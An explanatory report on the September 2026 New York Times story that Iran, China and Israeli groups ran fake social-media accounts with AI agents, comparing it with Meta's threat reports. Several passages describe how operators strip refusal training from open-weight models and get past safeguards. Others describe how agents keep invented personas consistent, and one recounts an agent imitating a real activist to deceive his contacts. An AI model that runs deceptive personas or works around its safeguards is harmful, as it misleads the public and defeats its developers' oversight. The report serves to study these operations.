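# The Iranian fake-account network that US officials said was run by AI agents (September 2026)

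## What are influence operations, fake-account networks and AI agents?

An influence operation is an organised effort to shift opinion in a target audience while hiding who is behind it. Governments, political parties and companies working for paying clients all run such operations. On social media, they usually use a network of fake accounts posing as ordinary people, journalists or local news outlets. According to The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026), the New York Times reported in September 2026 that Iran, China and groups in Israel had given much of this work to AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out a series of steps.

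### Personas, networks and attribution

Influence operations overlap with disinformation, which is false content spread on purpose, but an operation can rely almost entirely on true or slanted material. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told PolitiFact's Tuquero (2026) that Iran's covert content is "biased and covertly placed, but it is rarely wholly invented". An operation also need not aim to persuade. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) describes Russian operations that try to change what people talk about and rarely try to change what they believe.

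The basic unit is the persona, an invented identity with a name, picture and biography that a fake account presents as a real person. In a hypothetical example, an operator opens an Instagram account for "Dana Whitfield", a hospital nurse in Columbus, Ohio, with an AI-generated portrait. For four months the operator avoids politics, posting jokes about night shifts, following other nurses and congratulating strangers on passing their exams. The account gathers 3,000 followers, most of them nurses. The operator then posts about hospital closures, later blames a senator for them, and by autumn is posting opinions about a war. Dana's followers believe these opinions come from a colleague they have known since spring.

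Real operators work in much the same order. Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, told Tuquero that Iranian campaigns create accounts by hand, establish them in particular online communities and only later use that standing to push an agenda. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes operators in France and Spain who did something similar with advertising, with targets that included Mali and Senegal. They first built a real audience with patriotic but non-political ads, which avoided Meta's rules on political advertising, and then put political posts into the same people's feeds.

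A single fake account like Dana's reaches few people, so operators run many accounts and give them different jobs. One Israeli operation that Meta removed used a system its operators called "Mother-Child," in which a few main accounts posted the message and clusters of automated fake accounts commented underneath to make the posts look popular.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removes these networks under a rule against coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB), its term for accounts working together under false identities to mislead people about who runs them. The rule applies regardless of what the accounts post and whether their operators are foreign or domestic. If Dana belongs to such a network, her jokes about night shifts violate the rule as much as her post about the senator does, and a network that shared only accurate news would violate it too. When Meta announces a CIB removal,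 it is claiming that the people behind the accounts lied about who they were, not necessarily that the posts were false or that a government paid for them.

Attribution is the judgement of who is behind an operation, together with the evidence for it. Technical traces may show only that a network originated in a particular country. Naming the company or agency that ran it takes more evidence. "State-backed" is a stronger claim than "originating in", because it means that a government directed, paid for or supported the work. The country a network originated in may not be the country behind it, because operators hire abroad. Meta traced the French and Spanish network to freelancers who were probably working for Russians and helped them hide where the operation came from. A government may also be involved in a way that is hard to establish. *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During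 the 2026 Conflict*, an analysis by the security company Recorded Future, covers a popular series of pro-Iranian AI videos that state outlets recirculated almost as soon as they appeared. The company had no proof that the state made the videos, so it described them as "likely state-backed and approved, even if not state-produced".

### Bots, chatbots and agents

News reports often use "bot" or "AI-powered" for three different arrangements: a scripted program, a person with a chatbot, and an AI agent. They differ in how an operator would get Dana to reply to a journalist's post about gas prices.

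A scripted bot repeats fixed actions. For example, a programmer can set it to post one of ten stored sentences two minutes after any of fifty chosen journalists posts the words "gas prices". The bot cannot distinguish a news story from a joke. If a journalist replies to ask where in Ohio the account's supposed owner lives, the bot does nothing or posts another stored sentence. When hundreds of accounts follow the same rule, they post the same sentences at the same intervals, a pattern platforms can look for. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues note in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) that detection has generally relied on accounts behaving too much alike to be independent.

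A worker with a chatbot reads the journalist's post, asks the chatbot for three replies in the voice of a tired nurse, picks one and pastes it into Instagram. The text is new and fits the conversation. But the worker still has to find the journalist, decide whether to reply, post the reply and remember what Dana said last week. The chatbot makes each worker faster, but the number of accounts still depends on the number of workers.

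An operator gives an AI agent a goal and a set of tools, which are functions such as reading a message or making a payment, and the agent works out the steps. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on controlling AI agents, describes this process as a loop. A control program gives a language model the task and a record of everything done so far, and the model chooses the next tool call. The control program runs the tool and adds the result to the record. This repeats until the model decides that the task is complete.

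In Dana's case the goal might be "get Midwestern reporters into conversation". The model searches for recent posts and opens the one on gas prices. It reads in its notes that Dana drives forty minutes to work, and posts a reply about her commute. An hour later it checks for a response, finds the journalist's question, answers "Columbus" and saves a note of the exchange. If the journalist had ignored the reply, the model might have tried a different reporter or a different tone. The operator did not choose these steps or approve each one, and could check in once a week.

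*ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, uses the same features to define an autonomous agent as one that keeps information from one interaction to the next, makes plans with several steps, uses outside tools and can act without a person approving each step. One scale that the paper cites has five levels of autonomy, from a tool that needs an instruction for every action to a system with no human oversight.

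Some cases are hard to classify. Meta found that the Israeli operation had connected its accounts to a commercial AI model, which wrote comments to suit each post. If a fixed program decides when and where to comment and uses the model only for the wording, it is still a scripted bot, even though its comments are better written. Readers may not be able to tell from the posts alone whether a scripted bot or an agent produced them.

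For this reason Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, propose a ladder of four levels:

1. People use AI to write, translate or vary messages.
2. People direct a set of distinct personas that post coordinated content.
3. Agents change their messages or targets in response to engagement, and coordinate across accounts with less supervision.
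4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and redistribute tasks among themselves.

Schroeder and colleagues treat the top level as speculative and warn against mistaking coordination for autonomy, since one person can direct a thousand accounts to post together. As of October 2026, they saw no clear evidence of fully autonomous groups of agents running influence operations at scale, and expected mixtures of human and AI work to come first. The label "AI" is little help in judging which level an operation has reached, because every CIB network in Meta's August 2026 report used generative AI somewhere, for uses ranging from a profile photo to automated production of text, images and video.

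### Open-weight and closed models

A language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets their values. Whoever holds the file can control how it is used.

The developer of a closed model keeps the model's weights and lets people use the model only through its own service. ChatGPT and Claude work this way. Requests are processed on the company's servers, so the company can watch for misuse and cut a user off. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, alter them and run the model on their own machines. The press often calls these models "open-source".

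Safeguards are the training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. Meta's account of how it protects its AI products against hacking and fraud describes the usual layers. Developers train the model to decline certain requests. Separate programs, called classifiers, scan its inputs and outputs and block what breaks the rules. After release, monitoring systems look for patterns of misuse. Refusal training changes the model's weights, while the classifiers and monitoring run separately on the company's servers.

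Propagandists still use closed models. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) cites a September 2026 report by Anthropic, Claude's developer, as evidence that Iranian state propagandists had used Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI disrupted Russian and Iranian operations that had used ChatGPT and fake journalist personas to place propaganda in the media. But the developers could see what these users were doing and share that information. Meta found one Russian network, built around a fictitious think tank, after reviewing information from OpenAI.

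Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it outside the developer's servers, without the classifiers and monitoring that operate there. The downloaded model still has its refusal training, but the user can remove this by training it further on examples in which it complies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which more than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped to write, describes the safeguards on open-weight models as relatively easy to remove.

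The developer cannot then switch the model off, because it runs on a machine the developer does not control. The model can run without contacting the developer, who may not know that the copy exists. Taking down the download page stops new downloads from that page but does not affect existing copies. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that after release there is no way to roll back every copy or ensure that every copy receives safety updates. The spread and use of open models are also difficult to track, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

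Open weights are useful because outside researchers can examine the models for flaws and anyone can adapt them to a new purpose. An operator also gives up little quality by choosing an open-weight model. The *Singapore Consensus* puts these models roughly 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and a reply about gas prices doesn't require the best model. Schroeder and colleagues cite experiments in which small open-weight models on ordinary hardware cheaply produced short political messages in the voice of a persona, though they add that this does not establish what a whole campaign would cost.

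Even if an operation runs an open-weight model on a private machine, its accounts still have to log in to Instagram, where Meta can see what they do and close them.

### Iran, the war and the midterms

Iran has run covert accounts on Facebook and Twitter, now X, since 2010. The effort grew out of the 2009 protests, which some called the "Twitter Revolution". Tuquero writes that by 2011 the government had recruited thousands of people trained in blogging, content production and multimedia design, and had begun to create accounts that did not disclose their link to the state.

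Meta's running count gives a rough idea of how Iran compares with other countries. By August 2026 Meta had removed 53 CIB networks from Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China, up from 39, 31 and 11 in an earlier count reported by Social Media Today. The United States was the most frequent target worldwide. These figures cover only what Meta found on its own platforms, and a network of thirty accounts counts the same as one of a thousand. They are also sorted by where the networks came from, which doesn't establish that a state backed them.

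On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began coordinated airstrikes on Iran, which killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Low-level conflict continued into the middle of the year, according to Recorded Future. Iran also fought online. *In an asymmetrical war, Iran seeks an edge with its information war* (Myers, Hsu and Thompson) reported in March that the government had largely shut down the internet at home, so the intended audience appeared to be abroad. It also reported that many of the posts seemed to come from accounts run by people, not automated bots.

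By then, the US government had cut back its ability to monitor such campaigns. Tuquero notes that the second Trump administration closed the FBI's task force on foreign influence and the State Department's Global Engagement Center.

The war also took place in an election year, with US midterms on 3 November 2026, about six weeks after the Times report. In mid-October, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) cited people familiar with US intelligence who said that Russia had been the most aggressive in its online campaigns around the vote, with China and Iran also active. Officials feared that all three would use their newer AI methods to target the midterms, but it was not clear that they were doing so.

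## What did the New York Times report?

On Friday, 18 September 2026, the New York Times reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used AI agents to run fake accounts on American social media platforms. It relied mainly on unnamed US officials and security researchers. Within a day, news organisations in several countries had covered the article. The Express Tribune in Pakistan, which carried a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, and Al Bayan's *الاستخبارات الأمريكية تفكك شبكة «وكلاء ذكاء اصطناعي» إيرانية على وسائل التواصل* (2026) ("US Intelligence Dismantles Iranian 'AI Agent' Network on Social Media"), from the United Arab Emirates, give the most detail on Iran. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT* and the Russian-language IsraelInfo's *NYT*, both published in Israel, add more about the agents.

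Some of the Times's claims are about all the campaigns together, while others are about only Iran's or China's. The table lists the main claims and the people each outlet credits for them. "Not given" means the outlets credit only the Times.

| Claim | Campaigns | Original source | Outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators built the agents on open-weight Chinese models | All | US intelligence sources | IsraelInfo |
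| Hundreds of agents ran accounts on Facebook, Instagram, X and TikTok | All | Not given | The Express Tribune, The Jerusalem Post, Al Bayan |
| Agents did all or nearly all of the work | All | US officials and researchers | The Express Tribune, The Jerusalem Post |
| Operators got around safeguards | All, but perhaps not in every case | US officials | The Jerusalem Post, Al Bayan |
| The campaigns were crude | All | Security researchers; US intelligence sources | Al Bayan, IsraelInfo |
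| State-backed groups ran the campaigns | Iran and China | US intelligence agencies, technology companies and researchers | The Express Tribune |
| Accounts posed as ordinary Americans in large cities and opposed the Republican Party | Iran | Not given | The Express Tribune, Al Bayan |
| The accounts had nearly 80,000 followers and were active in the first half of 2026 | Iran | Not given | The Express Tribune, Al Bayan |
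| This campaign was the most worrying | Iran | US officials and researchers | Al Bayan |
| China tested the same methods | China | US officials | Al Bayan |

### What the agents did

The figure of "hundreds" of agents covers the Iranian, Chinese and Israeli campaigns together. Al Bayan reports that Iran's campaign used agents, but neither it nor The Express Tribune gives a number for Iran alone, so Iran's operators may have run most of the agents or only a few. The number of agents also doesn't determine the number of accounts, because one agent can run several accounts and several agents can share one.

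The outlets differ on how much of the work the agents did. In The Express Tribune, officials and researchers describe agents working in "nearly the entire process" of a campaign. The Jerusalem Post says "every stage", from opening the accounts to coordinating their messages. Al Bayan says only that AI can now carry out several parts of a campaign: opening accounts, producing content, posting it and interacting with other users.

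If "nearly" is accurate, people still did some of the work, and it would help to know which part. An agent could handle every stage without making the important decisions. In the hypothetical case of Dana Whitfield, the invented nurse from Columbus, an agent could open her account, generate her portrait, write her jokes about night shifts and answer strangers, while a person told it every Monday which senator to blame. That campaign would be somewhere in the middle of the ladder that Schroeder and colleagues propose, well below the top level, where agents revise the campaign's goals themselves.

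US officials also told the Times that these were, in The Express Tribune's wording, "among the first known cases" in which agents powered by Chinese models did nearly all of the work. That wording allows for earlier cases that nobody had detected, and for earlier campaigns whose agents ran on American models. The Jerusalem Post shortened this to "first-of-their-kind" campaigns in its opening sentence, but wrote "one of the first times" further down.

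Three weeks earlier, Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) had described the tactics of the Iranian network that Meta removed as not "especially novel". Meta wrote in the same month that it had not yet seen threat actors use agentic AI "extensively at scale". Neither statement directly contradicts the Times, because Axios was judging what Meta had disclosed, which did not include agents, and a few hundred agents in a crude trial might not count as extensive use. But Meta, which had the closest view of the Facebook and Instagram accounts, had not presented them as a breakthrough in automation.

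There are three versions of what happened to the safeguards:

- According to Al Bayan, officials said that operators had disabled, in a number of cases, the protections meant to stop AI systems from creating fake accounts or manipulating online discussion.
- According to The Jerusalem Post, officials said that developers had altered the models so that the agents could evade safeguards "designed to verify users" and to prevent manipulation.
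- According to IsraelInfo, the agents had no safeguards against this kind of activity.

The second version may combine two different obstacles. A model's refusal training can stop it from opening a fake account, but a platform's identity check, such as a code sent to a phone, can still block the account after an operator removes the refusals. The first version is the most limited, and it implies that some operators may have left the safeguards on. That is plausible, since a model is unlikely to refuse a request for a joke about a politician. Al Bayan does not specify whether operators disabled the safeguards in Iran's campaign.

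The experts the Times named spoke about what agents can do in general. According to The Jerusalem Post, Kyle Crichton of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that "agent-led campaigns" would probably become more common as the technology spreads, and that agents can "blend in and look more like a human user". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, explained to the Times why developers have little power to stop the misuse of open models. The claims about what agents did for Iran and China come from unnamed sources. Only one of the accused operators, the Tel Aviv company IntelEye, confirmed on the record that it used agents, and it said it was doing defensive research.

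### What the report added about Iran

The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities. The Express Tribune says they shared popular memes and anti-Republican opinions and tagged politicians and reporters, while Al Bayan says they commented on posts by journalists and politicians. Both outlets report that the accounts had about 80,000 followers and were active in the first half of the year.

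Nearly all of this had been public since August, when Meta described a network of 35 accounts from Iran with the same kinds of personas, the same politics and about 79,400 followers. Meta and the later reports were very probably describing the same network. Meta's figure counts Instagram accounts that followed the network. One person can have several accounts, so the later reports may overstate the audience by referring to "people".

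The Times reported that the network used AI agents and had state backing, neither of which Meta had said. Meta had written only that AI generated some of the content and that the network had "links to actors in Iran". For the claim of state backing, the Times cited an investigation by US intelligence agencies, technology companies and security researchers. Intelligence agencies can have evidence that a platform lacks, such as intercepted communications, so this claim may well be correct. However, The Express Tribune and Al Bayan name no Iranian agency or contractor and describe none of the evidence, so readers have to rely on the officials' word.

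The Times's sources thought the campaigns were crude but still worried about them, most of all Iran's. According to Al Bayan, the Iranian campaign stood out because its accounts used American identities to join American political debates. The researchers also considered more advanced future systems, which could imitate real users more closely and hold conversations that are hard to tell from human ones.

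So the officials were more concerned about the disguise and the target than about the quality of the work. This may be partly because US officials would naturally worry most about a campaign aimed at Americans, while IntelEye's accounts, though far more numerous, were posting about an Israeli election. Al Bayan does not explain how the campaigns were crude. The word could mean that the posts were clumsy, that the agents kept breaking down or that the accounts were easy to detect, and each would have different implications for how soon the problem gets worse.

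### What is known about the Chinese campaign

As other outlets reported it, the Times gave far less detail about China than about Iran. US investigators traced the Chinese campaign to a state-backed group, as they did Iran's, and it used agents built on Chinese models. Al Bayan writes that China "tested" the same methods, which suggests a trial rather than a large operation. Neither Al Bayan nor The Express Tribune gives the campaign's name, topics, number of accounts or number of followers.

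Meta's August report doesn't help here either. Besides the long-running Russian campaign Doppelganger, it contains case studies of nine networks, none of them from China. Meta may not have found the Chinese accounts, may have removed them without writing about them, or may have had few of them on its platforms.

One outside source, *More sophistication, less slop* by the US company Two Six Technologies, gives some sense of scale. The company tracks Russian and Chinese accounts on X and found that operators from the two countries were not widely using AI agents to create accounts. Each country had between 5,000 and 11,000 active fake accounts from 2024 to 2026, while their number of posts fell by half. The company concluded that the operators were probably using AI to write better posts rather than to post more.

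If the Chinese campaign had switched to agents on a large scale, these figures would probably show a jump in accounts or posts. A test with a few dozen agents would not have caused a visible jump, so the findings are compatible with the Times report if the campaign was small. The figures cover only X, so they would not include a campaign on TikTok or Instagram.

### How later coverage went further

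Al Bayan's headline credits US intelligence with dismantling the Iranian network, but nothing in the article supports this. The article describes officials and researchers talking to a newspaper. Meta removed the 35 accounts, and a spokesperson told Axios in August that the company had then shared information about the operation with US law enforcement.

Other outlets exaggerated the agents' independence. In *"מטריד ומסוכן במיוחד": "צבא הבוטים" של איראן* ("'Disturbing and Especially Dangerous': Iran's 'Bot Army'"), published by the Israeli news site Ynet, Adelson (2026) describes "fully autonomous" campaigns run by bot armies that no longer need a human operator in the background. Yet Adelson ends the same paragraph by saying that they work almost without human involvement, which is much closer to what the officials told the Times. Ynet probably didn't invent the word "autonomous", which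 appears in the web address of the Times article. But "fully" goes beyond the other accounts, and a month later Schroeder and colleagues still saw no clear evidence of fully autonomous operations.

The number of accounts also grew in other outlets' coverage. The Jerusalem Post's article opens with "thousands of fake accounts" operated by Iran, China and the Israeli groups. *צבא הבוטים החדש* ("The New Bot Army") (2026), from the Israeli news site Walla, mentions thousands of accounts and the Iranian network's American personas in the same sentence, so a reader could easily conclude that Iran ran thousands of fake American accounts.

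The thousands of accounts seem to come mostly from IntelEye, whose co-founder told the Times that the company had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked. If the Iranian campaign was the network that Meta removed, it had 35 accounts on Facebook and Instagram, plus any it ran on X or TikTok.

Smaller changes in the coverage affected what the accounts seemed to be posting and who seemed responsible. The Jerusalem Post writes that the agents filled the profiles with "false information" about politics, while The Express Tribune mentions only "posts about politics and current events", which, like a meme mocking a senator, are not necessarily false. IsraelInfo's headline lists "Israel" alongside China and Iran as a builder of bot armies, although the article says the Israeli campaigns belonged to private companies with no connection to the state.

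In an article about Iran, China and Israel, The Jerusalem Post also quotes Meta on a "technically significant development" in the malicious use of AI. The quote comes from a passage in Meta's report about threat actors "experimenting" with tools that automate the production and distribution of content. Meta wrote that it had disrupted several such networks, but the passage's only example is the Israeli operation whose automated accounts wrote comments with a commercial AI model. The passage does not mention Iran.

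The newspaper also left out the last four words of the quotation, in which Meta wrote of systems that can distribute content "with minimal human intervention per unit of output". The shortened version describes a campaign that hardly needs people, while the full version describes less human work for each post, which is compatible with a full office of people overseeing a very large number of posts.

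### Replies and political reactions

The Express Tribune, Al Bayan and IsraelInfo print no reply from Iran, China, Meta, X or TikTok, quote no member of Congress, and do not report whether the Times asked any of them for comment. None of the three articles carries a correction. But all three appeared within a day of the Times report, which left little time for a government to respond or for anyone to find a mistake.

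China rejected a separate US accusation about AI that month. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), published nine days before the Times report, covers claims that Chinese developers extract capabilities from American AI systems.

The coverage describes the mood in Washington more than any official response. According to Adelson, officials mainly feared that operators would use the technology widely to sway Americans before the November midterms. The article wrongly describes the midterms as elections for the presidency as well as Congress. IsraelInfo connected the story to an argument about the speed of AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown, and President Trump had condemned such calls. That argument was about AI in general, and the article reports no comment from Trump on the fake accounts.

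## Who did the accounts claim to be, whom did they address and what did they say?

Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published on 27 August, describes the Iranian network in two paragraphs. Neither The Express Tribune nor Al Bayan connects that network to the campaign in the Times report, so the match is an inference from shared details.

| Detail | The Times's Iranian campaign | The network in Meta's report |
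|---|---|---|
| Followers | Nearly 80,000 | About 79,400 accounts that followed at least one of the Instagram accounts |
| Claimed identity | Ordinary Americans | US-based individuals, such as activists, students and graphic designers |
| Claimed home | Major cities | Cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta |
| Approach to public figures | Tagged journalists and politicians | Tagged journalists and politicians |
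| Content | Popular memes and views critical of the Republican Party | Memes, anti-Republican views, the Israel-Palestine conflict and immigration |
| Period | First half of 2026 | No dates for the network, but the report mainly covers the first half of 2026 |

The follower count is the strongest evidence. Two separate Iranian campaigns might both pose as Americans in big cities, as many foreign operations do, tag the same kinds of people and attack the same party, but their follower counts would be unlikely to fall within one per cent of each other. Another recent Iranian network is a much weaker match. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, it had about 41,000 followers on Instagram, and Meta disrupted it in late 2025, before the period the Times gave.

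The Times may have taken these details from Meta. The Jerusalem Post quotes Meta's August report in its article on the Times investigation, so at least one of the two newspapers was using it. If the Times did rely on Meta, the two descriptions are almost certainly of the same network, but they count as only one source. The personas, the cities and the memes would all come from Meta's two paragraphs, and the dates might too. Meta's "first half of 2026" is when it did most of the work in the report, and the accounts could have opened well before that.

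The Times's sources may also have known of accounts that Meta did not count, because the Iranian, Chinese and Israeli campaigns between them also used X and TikTok. Meta mentions activity on other platforms in six of its nine case studies, but not in the one on this network. The network had 79,400 followers on Instagram alone, so if "nearly 80,000" is a total for all platforms, any accounts on X and TikTok added only a few hundred. The network may still have had small accounts there, and agents could have run those even if people ran the ones on Instagram.

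### The personas and their meme accounts

The network had 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts. Meta lists no Facebook groups or Pages (the public profiles that organisations and brands use) for it. Meta also reports no advertising spending by the network, although it gives figures of about $100 to about $27,600 for five of the other eight networks. The operators therefore seem to have built their following without paying Meta to promote their posts.

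Their personas managed what Meta calls "civic meme accounts". Meta does not define the term, but elsewhere in the report it uses "non-civic" for patriotic advertisements that did not fall under its rules on political advertising. Civic meme accounts therefore probably post jokes and captioned images about politics and public affairs.

Most of the audience seems to have followed the accounts for their memes. Axios, which received the findings from Meta before publication, reported on 27 August that the 79,400 followers belonged to the "inauthentic meme accounts". Meta's own wording is less specific and refers only to the Instagram accounts. If Axios is right, the deception was different from that in the hypothetical case of Dana Whitfield, whose followers trusted her because they thought they knew her. Someone who follows a page of political jokes may never wonder who runs it. Many real meme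 pages are anonymous, and their followers don't seem to mind.

The personas would have been more useful when the operators approached somebody. A reporter who received a message from a meme page might check who ran it and find a supposed student in Atlanta or designer in San Diego. Meta does not explain why the operators chose these roles, but they suit the work. A graphic designer has an obvious reason to make images, as an activist does to write to politicians. A freelance designer also has no employer for a suspicious reporter to call.

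It is less clear how much of each persona came from AI. Meta wrote that AI generated some of the content that the operators "produced and amplified", and Axios added that this included memes. Neither describes the personas' profile pictures or biographies. Meta's report also covers a Russian network that used AI-generated photos and videos of the same invented people, along with AI-generated biographies and research articles. The Express Tribune calls the Iranian accounts themselves "AI-generated", a stronger claim than any Meta published about them.

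Some of the stronger language about the network was in use before the Times report. The Axios article called the network an "AI operation" in its headline and the campaign "Iran-backed" in its text. Neither phrase appears in Meta's two paragraphs.

### How the operators looked for an audience

Meta says the operators first set up their personas and meme accounts and made contact with real users, then produced and spread content about American politics. Linvill described the same order for Iranian campaigns in general. According to The Record, David Agranovich, Meta's director of global threat disruption, gave reporters a similar account when he discussed the Iranian network disrupted in late 2025.

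The stages may have overlapped in this case. If the meme accounts were "civic" from the start, they were already posting about public affairs while they gathered followers. They would then have moved from general political humour to pushing chosen subjects more deliberately, and an ordinary follower might not have noticed the change.

Memes suited the first stage because people share them for fun. In *Iran’s Trolling Caught the U.S. Off Guard. Here’s How to Push Back*, Jessica Brandt discusses the memes that Iran's government and its supporters post openly. Brandt, who used to direct the US intelligence community's centre for countering foreign influence, writes that people see such content as entertainment before they recognise it as political messaging, and that "you can't fact-check a joke". Unlike a false news story, a picture that makes a senator look ridiculous may contain no claim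 for a fact-checker to test.

The operators also tried to get help from people who already had an audience. They tagged real journalists and politicians in their posts, which Meta says was meant to win "content collaboration". Axios reported that they also sent private messages asking high-profile political figures and news outlets to collaborate. These messages do not appear in Meta's two paragraphs. Neither Meta nor Axios gives the order of these steps, but the memes probably came first, since an account with no posts or followers has little to offer a politician.

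A collaboration with a real public figure would have given an account a larger potential audience and an endorsement. In a hypothetical example, a supposed student in San Diego runs a meme account with 5,000 followers, posts a joke about immigration raids and tags a member of Congress who has 400,000 followers. Instagram notifies the politician's office, which can ignore the tag, but does not send the post to the politician's followers. Instagram also lets one account invite another to co-author a post. If the office accepts an invitation from the student's account, the joke goes out to both sets of followers with the politician's name on it.

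Meta and Axios do not specify whether the operators used this feature or wanted something less formal, such as a shared campaign or an interview. A Meta spokesperson told Axios that none of the attempts succeeded, which presumably means that nobody agreed to work with the accounts. Some recipients may still have replied, and Meta would have seen little of any conversation that moved to email. The company has not named the people and outlets that the operators contacted, or given their number or political party. The accounts posted anti-Republican memes, so they may have written mostly to Democrats, but nothing published so far confirms this.

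The comments that Al Bayan mentions could reach the readers of a journalist's post, whereas a tag in the operators' own post mainly reaches the person tagged. Replying to strangers in an existing conversation is also closer to what people fear from AI agents. Al Bayan may have taken the detail about comments from the Times, or it may have paraphrased "tagging" loosely.

Meta says only that the network targeted people in the United States, with no breakdown by state, age or party. The content suggests that the accounts mostly attracted people who already disliked the Republican Party, because few others would follow a page that mocks it. These people would need little persuading, but an operator could still make them angrier, draw their attention to a particular subject or give them images to pass on to friends who are less sure.

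### What they posted

Meta says the accounts posted about immigration, the Israel-Palestine conflict and American politics, "including anti-Republican views". It gives their position only on American politics, though Iranian accounts that opposed Republicans were probably also critical of Israel and of President Trump's immigration policy. JNS's *Meta removes 35 accounts of Iranian-linked network targeting US users* quotes the same passage from Meta.

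Neither Meta's report nor the Axios article includes an example of the posts or an account name. Meta's report does include examples from several of the other operations, such as the Instagram profile of "Ani, 25", a supposed Armenian living in Berlin, and comments that automated accounts posted for the Israeli network. Without similar examples from the Iranian network, outsiders can't judge whether its jokes were funny, whether its English was convincing, how openly it attacked particular politicians or whether its posts were crude in the way the Times's sources described.

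Meta shares some technical evidence with outside researchers through *Threat Research Indicators*, a public repository that has an entry for an Iran-based operation targeting the United States in the second half of 2026. The repository is meant to help researchers look for traces of the same operations on other websites, which could eventually help settle whether the Iranian operators were also active on X or TikTok. Meta warns that sharing an operation's links or engaging with them is not enough to make an account part of the campaign. Real Americans who liked or reposted the memes would leave some of the same traces as the operators.

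Meta's summary does not list the war, or Iran itself, among the accounts' themes, although accounts active in the first half of 2026 would have been posting through four months of the war. The operators may have avoided a subject that could have exposed them. Alternatively, Meta may have left it out of a short summary, or most of the posts may date from before the war.

Meta mentions no election or candidate in connection with this network, although it names the vote in question when it describes networks that targeted elections in Hungary, Armenia and France. Attacks on Republicans in an election year could affect a campaign, but they don't establish that the operators were targeting the midterm elections on 3 November.

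### What aims the posts fit

Iran's public messaging gives some indication of what its government wants from American audiences. When Trump demanded that Iran open the Strait of Hormuz, Tehran replied, "We've lost the keys." Brandt argues that such jokes are part of a wider effort to weaken American influence abroad and make Americans more reluctant to support military action. Iran also plays on divisions in the United States, including those over race and US relations with Israel. *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, likewise finds that Iran appears to be targeting Western audiences to undermine support for the war.

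Some of the network's themes fit that aim. A Republican president was fighting Iran alongside Israel, so posts that damaged his party or made Americans less sympathetic to Israel could have reduced support for the war without mentioning it. The posts about immigration are harder to explain this way, and fit better with an effort to aggravate existing disputes or simply to give an anti-Republican audience material it would enjoy and share.

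Meta reports only anti-Republican views from the Iranian network, which suggests an attempt to hurt one party. If the operators had mainly wanted to set Americans against each other, they might have posted on both sides, as other operators have. CSIS describes Iran-linked accounts that promoted both liberal and conservative criticism of Israel's war with Hamas, probably to inflame tensions within Israel. According to The Jerusalem Post, agents run by the Israeli company IntelEye posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Meta's summary is short, though, and it uses the word "including", so the Iranian network may also have made other kinds of posts.

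The operators may also have been building an audience before they talked about the war, since political memes are an easy way to attract one. In that case, the posts that Meta saw would reflect what American Instagram users like more than what the operators eventually meant to tell them. Dated posts would help to separate these explanations by showing whether the subjects changed after the bombing began.

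## How do AI agents run fake accounts, and did they run these?

By late 2026, AI agents could do most of the work of running a network like the Iranian one, from writing biographies to answering comments. Establishing that they did so here is harder, because an agent runs on its operator's computer and a platform sees only the resulting logins and posts. Developers of closed models can see more because they can read operators' requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine influence operations that used its model Claude. It doesn't connect any of them to the network that Meta removed, but they show which parts of a campaign operators hand to AI.

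### Obtaining accounts and building personas

An agent that can use a web browser can fill in a sign-up form, but platforms check new users, so many operators buy existing accounts instead. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts in Pakistan that someone had mass-produced, probably to keep until they were old enough to look established. That case concerned fraud, but the French and Spanish influence operation also seems to have got some of its profiles from account farms. Usually a person finds and pays the seller, and software does the rest. Anthropic says it traced a commercial platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia to the Istanbul company BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri. The platform managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X and ran ordinary-looking activity on each one for a while before using it.

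Al Bayan says AI created the Iranian accounts. Meta doesn't say how they were created. Only 35 were on its platforms, few enough for one person to have opened by hand over a few weeks.

A language model can invent a persona in seconds, but keeping it consistent is harder. If the hypothetical nurse Dana Whitfield says in April that her only children are two sons, she shouldn't mention a daughter in June. An agent can store such facts in a file and read them before each post. Anthropic found a similar system in an operation it linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group. The operators shared an AI agent whose memory files held banned words, approved sources and rules for managing accounts. They also had it read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and talk to his contacts, who apparently didn't know AI was involved.

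Models can now keep a persona's appearance consistent too. A Russian network aimed at Armenia made videos that matched its personas' profile photos, which Meta thinks would once have taken a lot of manual work. People still usually decide whom a persona should appeal to. The Iranian network's personas included activists, students and graphic designers, but it is not known whether a person or a model came up with them.

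### Writing posts and replying to people

AI has been most useful to operators for producing content. In one case Anthropic reported, a single person in rural Bangladesh wrote a program that prompted Claude for fixed batches of 15 headlines, 3 invented news stories and 15 image descriptions. The program produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories. The material was converted to audio and video, and a second program queued the results on YouTube, sometimes months ahead.

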